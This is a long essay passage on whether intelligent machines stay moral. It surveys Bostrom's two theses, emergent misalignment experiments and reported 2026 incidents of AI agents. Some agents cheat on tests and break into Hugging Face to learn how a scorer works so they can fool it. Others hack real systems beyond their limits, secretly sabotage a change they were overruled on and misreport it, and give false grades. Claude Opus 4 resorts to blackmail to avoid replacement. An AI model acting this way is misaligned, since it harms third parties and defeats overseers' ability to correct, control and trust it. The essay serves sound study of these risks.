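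In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, lists three conditions that must hold for this idea to protect people from a superintelligent machine. There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover it, and any such agent that knows it must be compelled to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three. Someone who gave the first condition an 80 percent chance, and each of the others 80 percent if the ones before it were true, would give all three together only about a 51 percent chance, and Häggström is more sceptical than that.

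For intelligence to bring safety, the true morality would also have to favour keeping people alive. Häggström recalls that Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), considers what would follow if the right thing to do were to maximise pleasure. A machine that knew this would have a strong moral reason to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which would not be human brains. As a compromise, Bostrom suggests leaving people the Milky Way and converting the rest of the accessible universe. So even if intelligence does bring morality, a perfectly moral machine might kill everyone.

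### Bostrom's two theses

The orthogonality thesis is a modern version of what Plato and Aristotle said about clever rogues. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is roughly Aristotle's cleverness. He argues that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. He allows a few exceptions, since a very simple mind could not hold very complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

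Hume's theory would support the thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. He argues that even if some beliefs can motivate people by themselves, a highly intelligent agent might never acquire those beliefs, or might have other desires strong enough to override them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for any that fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, even if some moral facts would move anyone who fully understood them, a machine could be a superb planner without being able to understand them.

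This is a good defence, but it makes the thesis less informative. The thesis now covers only one part of what people mean by reason, so a critic can accept it and still expect real minds to usually develop the other parts.

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, covers five means that agents may use to reach their goals: staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring resources. Even an agent with a modest goal may pursue these. Suppose an agent wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to count them again and again. Each count makes success slightly more certain, so if using resources has no downside for the agent and it values nothing else, it never has a reason to stop. Bostrom concludes that a machine built to calculate pi might cooperate with people for as long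 as that helped, then destroy them when it expected to get more digits by doing so.

### Whether a clever machine would question its goals

Müller and Cannon accept both the orthogonality thesis and the claim that a superintelligent AI would be out of human control, but they think the two use "intelligence" in different senses. A machine that escapes human control would need general intelligence, like a person's but greater. The orthogonality thesis is true only of *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find means to a given goal. The argument that such an AI threatens human survival relies on both claims, so it doesn't work if the word changes meaning between them.

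Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary program that is superhumanly good at the board game Go. According to people who worry about such machines, the program could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. To work out either, it has to think about things outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it would then be unable to think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They expect a machine with the general's abilities to reflect on its goals, as people do.

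Häggström replies that the machine could have all these thoughts but would judge them by the goal it already had. Suppose a machine that maximises paperclips wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps the one it has. It would change only in unusual cases, such as if a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it changed, and promised it a huge number of them if it did.

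The example of the general fits Häggström's reply, because the general gives up the battle to win the war but never questions whether to win it. People sometimes change even their deepest goals, but they usually care about several things at once. Müller and Cannon mention an adult who lets a child win at chess. The adult cares about both the game and the child's enjoyment, and can weigh one against the other. A program whose only goal was to win at Go would have no other goal to weigh against it.

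Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent machine can have a stable final goal, which his opponents doubt. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* also questions whether a rational agent would preserve its goals. It argues, roughly, that an agent that drops a goal is not failing to pursue it, because the agent no longer has that goal. But the agent has to decide whether to drop the goal while it still has it, when dropping the goal looks like a bad way to achieve it.

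So Müller and Cannon do not show that a brilliant machine with a terrible goal is impossible. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. A machine could bankrupt the owner of Wiener's bottle factory whether or not it counts as superintelligent.

### From possible to likely

The orthogonality thesis leaves open which of the possible minds people will build. In a footnote, Bostrom adds that giving a superintelligent machine a particular goal might be hard in practice. So Pinker can agree that goals are separate from intelligence and still expect no catastrophe.

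Instrumental convergence is supposed to show that the danger is likely, not just possible. If nearly every goal gives a machine a reason to seize power, it matters much less which goal the machine has. But in *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he won't try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work.

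Gallow then imagines a perfectly rational agent called Sia, whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. In any single decision, she is equally likely to prefer either of two options. She therefore has no general preference for resources or survival, but Gallow finds three weaker tendencies.

Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. In many simple cases, she is also more likely to keep her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and choose between A and B, or change them and certainly end up with A. If these three outcomes are equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her desires two times out of three. Finally, she tends to choose options that allow more choices later. If someone offers her five prizes, one a day, and she can take only one, there is a one in five chance that she will want the first, so she will probably wait.

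None of these is the same as wanting power or even wanting to survive. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she survives. Her preference for having more choices later makes her more likely to choose roulette. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false.

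A defender of the thesis could reply that comparing options in pairs misses a pattern across the whole set. Suppose Sia has ten plans, and nine of them begin with staying switched on. If she is equally likely to prefer each plan, there is a 90 percent chance that her favourite begins with staying on. Gallow's third tendency covers part of this, and its strength depends on the decision she faces. In an online reply to critics, Gallow says that he uses standard expected utility theory and that anyone who dislikes his way of assigning probabilities to desires should suggest a better one.

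Predictions about what an AI system will want should take training into account, because developers don't pick its goals at random from every conceivable desire. Gallow thinks it's fair to assume that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. This makes most strange goals much less likely, but it doesn't show that training will produce exactly what the developers intended.

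The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) thinks the argument needs a much stronger claim than its defenders usually support. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So defenders of the argument must show that a machine would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and would care too little about the consequences to hold back. Showing that power would be useful to the machine, or even that it would seek some, is not enough.

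Thorstad also examines a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) that people often cite in support of convergence. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down or end up in one of four other states, and it values one of these five states above the rest. Shutdown has the highest value in only one-fifth of the possible ways to arrange the values among the states, so in this sense "most" sets of values favour staying on.

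Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Because there are many other terrible things he could do to her, most ways of shuffling his values would favour one of them, but this doesn't mean he is decent only by luck. He also suggests replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it might count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same method of counting implies that most agents would choose to go there. A defender could say that an intelligent agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, in the original result as well as in Dreamland.

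These are strong objections to treating the theorem as a forecast. But Thorstad's comparison with himself assumes that training will do for a machine what his upbringing did for him, which is one of the things in dispute. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He argues that power is useful for most final goals, but that it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. In such cases, convergence does not help predict what the agent will do. It is more useful for predicting agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which are the agents Bostrom is worried about.

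### What language models add

Thorstad also argues that language models understand morality too well to make the mistakes in Russell's examples. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can produce good moral reasoning, but it is weaker evidence of how an AI agent would act, because the model only had to write an answer, and someone clever but immoral, like Plato's rogue, could probably have written a good one too.

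Experiments that change a model's behaviour through training are more informative. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant helping with a program supplied code with a security flaw and did not tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a small set of questions they had selected, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice in response to harmless requests. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

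The researchers also ran a version in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but the broad misalignment did not appear, so the flaws in the code were not enough to cause it. It seems to matter that the assistant in the original examples was quietly harming someone who trusted it.

One proposed explanation is that a model learns from its pretraining text to write like many kinds of people and characters. When further training rewards it for deceiving users, the easiest adjustment may be to write more like a character who deceives, and such characters tend to have other vices. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found some support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern of activity inside the model that strongly controlled how misaligned its answers were, and called it a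 "toxic persona". Training the model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

Later work suggests that the effect depends partly on what the model was like before the narrow training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the misalignment is broad, but that some questions bring out much worse answers than others. The researchers could predict some of this variation from the model's internal activity when it processed the same questions before the narrow training. They also found that the training changed this activity in moderately to highly similar ways on the training examples and the test questions. This fits the idea that the training changes something general in the model as well as its behavior on one task.

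These results challenge the view that intelligence keeps a system moral. The retrained model could still write code and coherent answers, but its apparent values had changed. Socrates's view that wrongdoing comes from ignorance does not easily explain this change, because nobody had taught the model a false theory of ethics.

But the retrained model behaves more like a villain it has learned to imitate than like an intellect without values. A machine whose only goal was to write insecure code would have no reason to offer opinions about slavery, and a careful schemer would have kept them to itself. The model resembles Radius in *R.U.R.*, who got his ideas about domination from human books, more than it resembles Colossus.

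The experiments also suggest that a language model's values are linked, so training that changes one may change others. Gallow's random sample of desires is therefore a poor model of these systems. The links could help developers, since Wang and colleagues needed only a few hundred examples to undo the damage. They could also be dangerous, because a small mistake in the training data may have effects that nobody would guess from reading the data. The word "villain" suggests a more consistent character than the experiments found, since about 80 percent of the retrained model's answers to the selected questions were not misaligned. Bostrom's arguments are about an agent that protects one final goal, and it is not clear how far they apply to a system whose apparent values can change from one answer to the next.

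## Whether AI failures so far resemble the stories

Until recently, people who argued about whether machines would behave like Colossus had little to go on except thought experiments and small tests. In 2026, AI companies and government testers reported that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, tried to deceive strangers and cheated on tests. On 30 September a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI" on such incidents. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

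To match a case to one of the three types of story, investigators need some idea of what the system was trying to do. They can read a record of the agent's actions and often its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, though this isn't always an accurate account of why it acted.

### Cheating on a test

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, could program. METR usually measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, based on the hours a skilled person would need. The test has over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same tools. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

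The model's score was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR didn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. To see how the treatment of cheating can change a result, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if only the six honest attempts count, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success.

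This is specification gaming, and it resembles the bottle factory. The testers wanted to know how well the model could program, and the model found other ways to get a passing mark. But it only partly matches the literal-minded servant, because some of the model's methods broke the rules of the task. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour, and there is no such concealment in Goethe's story of the broom.

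METR found the cheating partly reassuring because it was easy to spot, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. On this reasoning, neither frequent nor rare cheating is clearly good news. METR said outsiders can't tell whether a model is behaving better or hiding its misbehavior without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

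### The intrusion into Hugging Face

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be hacked in the intended way.

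Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got deep into its systems.

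Parts of the record read like the last act of *R.U.R.* One agent wrote in its chain of thought, "We've found other agents!" The agents referred to themselves as a collective and took orders from coordinators. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances, so the others could learn from the results.

Their goal was much less dramatic. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would check their records and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI wasn't using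 such a scorer, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

Unlike the literal-minded servants in the stories, these agents knew they were disobeying. Their instructions were to use only the intended weakness, but one reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This supports Russell's reply to Pinker, since the agents understood what people wanted and did something else.

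The failures so far don't fit the story of the rebellious creation much better. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents tampered with records to fool the scorer and showed little sign of trying to hide from people. Their loyalty to one another resembles that of Capek's Robots, but an OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations.

The cold reasoner is the closest match, because the agents gave very little weight to Hugging Face's interests in their plans. They had something like scruples, but these only rarely changed what they did. In one case, an agent decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. In another, an agent vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access because it considered this manipulation, and the agent that had suggested the plan obeyed.

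The attack also gives mixed support to instrumental convergence. Of the 100 sampled agents, 66 showed a broader interest in acquiring passwords or computing infrastructure, much as the thesis predicts. But some agents ended their own runs for the benefit of others. One that had most of its time left concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Many of these agents thought they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little reason to stay on, just as Russell's coffee robot would have little reason to if nobody wanted coffee. HAL and Claude Opus 4, which tried blackmail in a 2025 test to avoid being replaced, would have been poor guides to how these agents behaved.

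The figures about motives are the weakest part of the investigation. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, analyse most of it. They had no time to check its classification of motives closely, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry and could remove confidential details from the report.

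### Strangers and pretend targets

Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on a hacking challenge in simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, to see the most they could do. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

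In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer who maintained the project. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The comparison fits in one respect. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave strangers alone, because it hadn't been clear that a model trained to behave well needed to be told. Wiener expected trouble from this kind of unspoken condition. But an agent that disguises its work when someone objects has some idea of what people don't want, which makes it more like the cold reasoner.

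Bad instructions are only part of the explanation. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. In others, the agent behaved the same way even though it had everything it needed. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that the company's models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models connected. The models kept writing that the internet they had reached was a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the exercise.

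By September Anthropic had changed its mind, and it now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", meaning that the models read the evidence in whatever way let them carry on. It found no goals beyond the assigned task. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords from one of them to enter a security company's database. Researchers edited the evidence the model had seen and reran the model from various points in the record. Making it clearer that the setting was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise a real system.

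Mythos 5 behaved more like a person who avoids finding out something inconvenient, a fault that none of the three story types quite has. The broom understands nothing, and Colossus understands the facts but doesn't care. HAL, as Michael Shallis reads the character, comes closest because it treats the astronauts' alarm as proof that they aren't committed to the mission.

The other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped, though in most reruns it carried on. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems after trying and failing to abort its task. That model was in the position of the broom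 in Goethe's ballad, but in the ballad it is the apprentice who can't find the word to end the job.

The closest match for the ballad came in October. A research company called Trajectory Labs told about 40 agents to obtain the official answers to nonexistent mathematics problems, supposedly from a test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account based on a report by BleepingComputer, the agents searched Epoch's live website for administrators' passwords and posed as its staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed and went back to the real one. Nobody had told them to break in anywhere. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch couldn't confirm.

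### Disobedience on principle

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a study Anthropic published in July, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models from six developers into simulated jobs and looked for situations in which the models behaved badly.

In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro works for a team that plans to remove part of another model's capacity for introspection. Gemini has objected that the model might then be unable to withdraw its consent, but the project leader has overruled it. In one run, Gemini secretly replaced the planned change with one that did nothing, reported that all had gone well, and admitted the truth only when the leader asked direct questions. Gemini interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, interfered secretly once in 20 runs. The ten other models never interfered secretly in a total of 200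 runs, though all of them sometimes did so openly.

In another experiment, models had to grade records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an unethical order. The correct grade was "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong grade 85.6 percent of the time when it was told that the correct grade would help train such refusals out of future models, and 16.7 percent of the time when it was told that the wrong grade would do so. Stricter instructions reduced the 85.6 percent rate to 6.7 percent, mostly because the model declined to give any grade.

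These are the best examples of the rebellious creation in the record, with machines defying the people in charge for the sake of other machines or of a moral principle. They are also the worst examples of intellect without morality. By their own account, the models acted because they cared about consent, surveillance or suffering. Anyone who thinks that giving a machine moral concern will make it obedient is making much the same mistake as Helena in *R.U.R.*

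The rates are not forecasts. Lynch and colleagues adjusted the sabotage simulation until it produced interesting failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the main models they used to do this. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but these numbers are too small to show whether the suspicion made a difference.

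They also mention a real incident that is closer to the story of Frankenstein's creature. A volunteer rejected code that an autonomous agent had submitted to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, and the agent published a personal attack on him. The attack looks like revenge, although the researchers describe it as an attempt to make him reverse his decision.

### The cases against the types

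| Case | Where it happened | What the system seemed to want | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's measurement | Test | A passing mark | Literal-minded servant, in part |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Test that spread to real systems | To learn how the test was scored | Cold reasoner |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Test with internet access | To finish the challenge | Cold reasoner |
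| Anthropic's break-ins | Tests with internet access by mistake | To finish the challenge | None exactly |
| Agents on Epoch AI's website | Experiment that reached a real site | Answers that didn't exist | Literal-minded servant |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's sabotage | Simulation | To protect another model | Rebellious creation |
| False grades | Simulation | To protect future models' values | Rebellious creation, in part |

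The cold reasoner fits two of the most serious cases, but the agents in those cases were trying to pass tests, a much smaller goal than governing the world, as Colossus sets out to do in the film.

Counting rows would be misleading, because people chose which cases to publish. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. The most striking ones are likely to get the fullest write-ups, which is another example of good-story bias. Several of the cases also come from hacking tests, where someone had told the agents to attack something, so it's not surprising that their failures look like attacks.

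After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no others as severe. This is fairly reassuring evidence that serious cases are rare, but an earlier, narrower search had missed the fourth incident, and most of the records didn't come from hacking tests.

The last two columns of the table also depend on guesses about motive. Anthropic admits that in July, when it relied on what the models had written, it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed". At that time, the break-ins by its own models would have gone under "the literal-minded servant".

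People can see a resemblance to the stories even when there was no AI incident. In November, computer failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority. The homeland security secretary said on television that one of his technology contacts suspected that a superintelligence was responsible, although the secretary himself was 98 percent certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the causes were a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

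### Wrong settings, late discoveries and human culprits

Most of the real incidents began with an ordinary human mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that its models got onto the internet through a misconfiguration in an outside company's test, while AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. OpenAI gave its agents many tasks that they couldn't complete as instructed. "Computers Don't Argue", in which a wrong code turns a book-club bill into a murder charge, is probably the story that best prepares readers for such mistakes.

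The people responsible were also slow to find out. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI noticed unusual activity only on 19 July, and said publicly on 21 July that its agents were involved. Two of the first three organisations that Claude models broke into hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them, according to the news site Forkast. The fourth break-in happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. Wiener's patient with ataxia, who can't sense where his own limbs are, is a better comparison than HAL, whose crew know within hours that something is wrong.

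Sometimes a machine does harm because its user wants it to. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about thirty organisations, a few of them successful. In another of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, the founder of a failing company wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent investors the founder's misleading figures and removed the payment from a spreadsheet, but refused to rewrite the board minutes. The number of runs in which a model tampered with company records ranged from none out of 20 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to all 20 for DeepSeek V4.

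The founder's case fits Chiang and Heffernan's explanation, because he gained from what the machine did, as Uber did from its car loans. The Hugging Face attack fits less well, because OpenAI didn't want it and gained nothing from it. Commercial haste may still have contributed, but Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate OpenAI's safeguards, so their findings can't show whether it did.

### Failures without a purpose

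In all three types of story, the harm follows from a purpose, even one as simple as filling a bath. Real AI failures may have no purpose behind them. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspected this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, but wasn't sure.

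In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of AI failure is of this kind. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors into *bias*, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, and *variance*, which changes. In the simplest version of the method, the average squared error equals the bias squared plus the variance.

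Suppose the owner of the bottle factory wants 100 bottles a month and tries three machines.

| Bottles made each month | Bias squared | Variance | Average squared error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 90 or 110, at random | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 or 120, at random | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

A machine that always makes 110 bottles has the wrong target, while one that makes either 90 or 110 has the right target on average but misses it each time. The researchers call the share in the last column *error-incoherence*. A high share means that a model's errors are inconsistent, not that it makes many of them.

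The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on tasks that included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. This also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time, whereas HAL would probably have been consistent.

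The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than small ones on easy questions, but no more consistently, and sometimes less so, on the hardest questions. Hägele and colleagues expect that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will often resemble industrial accidents, and that steady pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely.

The incidents of 2026 support this only in part. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs and behaved acceptably in the rest, so its conduct varied a great deal. But in one of the 9, an agent kept up a scheme involving invented people over many steps. The method compares separate attempts, so it can show that a model is unpredictable without showing that it lacks a purpose during a single attempt. At Hugging Face, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined the attack,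 which looks like a consistent error. However, they were reading one another's messages, so they can't be counted as 533 separate attempts.

Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, where they thought the training objective matched what people wanted. But they worry that where it doesn't match, variance will shrink as models improve, leaving steady pursuit of the wrong objective as the main source of error. This is the kind of failure in the bottle factory example, and it may be what happened with the agents that chased a score at METR and OpenAI. Nobody outside OpenAI can say for certain, because the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour.

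## Whether stories about AI shape how AI systems behave

By the end of *R.U.R.*, the Robots justify killing and domination with what they have read in human books. Language models also learn from human books, including stories about machines that turn on people, so a model that behaves like HAL may be copying HAL. Researchers use the term *self-fulfilling misalignment* for misaligned behaviour that a model learns from text describing misaligned AI. If it is common, the old stories help cause the behaviour they describe, which makes it harder to tell whether their warnings were right.

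### How a model could learn to act like a character

To predict a story well in pretraining, a model needs some idea of how the characters behave. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two versions of BERT, an early language model, one trained only on Wikipedia and the other on both Wikipedia and novels. The passages where the novels helped most suggest that BERT learned about characters from fiction.

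Some of those characters are machines. In most stories that begin with a computer finding out that its owners plan to switch it off, the computer resists, because a story in which it waited quietly would be dull. A model that predicts such stories well will predict that the computer resists, so good-story bias may affect the model as well as the audience.

Post-training then gives the model a particular character to play, usually a helpful assistant. Developers can't supply examples for every situation, and where there are few, the model may fall back on whatever usually comes next in similar text.

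Text that a model learns early can also change what it learns later. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on documents explaining a preference for certain cheeses. The first copy's documents attributed the preference to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on identical examples of cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second favoured pro-American political opinions.

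The text that influences a model's behavior may not mention machines. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated which pretraining documents most influenced a model to answer that it didn't want to be shut down. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that one of the most influential was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

### The blackmail test

The best-known case of an AI system acting like a film villain comes from a 2025 test. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to invented emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, according to the Anthropic report that Simon Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*.

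Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies as email agents in simulated businesses, The Decoder reports. In one scenario, a manager was about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96 percent of its runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95 percent, GPT-4.1 in 80 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent, according to *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*.

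These rates depend heavily on how the researchers built the scenario. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of the causes, includes some of the models' reasoning. In those examples, the model's goal of serving American interests conflicts with the company's new priorities. The chief executive has approved the shutdown, a colleague has argued against it and failed, and the model can do little except read and send emails. The affair is the only thing it has that might stop the manager. The 96 percent figure therefore describes a situation in which the honest options had little chance of working, and it can't be used to estimate how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. TechTalks' *Key lessons from Anthropic's 'agentic misalignment' study* quotes the researchers' finding that models which normally refuse harmful requests sometimes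 chose blackmail when their goals required it.

The models' reasoning closely resembles Russell's argument about the coffee robot. One model wrote of its ability to serve American interests that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability". Another, Grok 3 Beta, called the blackmail "risky and unethical" and recommended it anyway. This is consistent with instrumental convergence, but also with what a computer in a thriller would say at this point in the plot. The reasoning alone can't show whether the model worked out the plan from its goal or recognised the kind of story it was in.

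### Anthropic's explanation

Kutasov and colleagues considered three hypotheses about this behaviour. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded it by accident. It might have spread from other training, such as training to improve the model's abilities. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model went back to what it had learned in pretraining.

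They now think the third hypothesis is largely right. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, while the blackmail test had the model act as an agent. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it predicted an AI in such a story would.

Some of their evidence comes from a related test in which Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. The model behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it called the AI Claude. Safety training had apparently taught the model more about how Claude behaves than about how AIs in general behave. But the model still misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem.

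The researchers also tried to change what the model expected of AIs. They took a model that had been through pretraining only and trained it on invented stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. The stories weren't about blackmail or anything else in the tests. After some general training in conversation, this model misbehaved significantly less than one that had skipped the stories. With a larger collection, which combined documents about the constitution with stories of well-behaved AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65 percent to 19 percent. (The 65 percent is the rate for an experimental model, so it isn't comparable with Claude Opus 4's 96 percent.)

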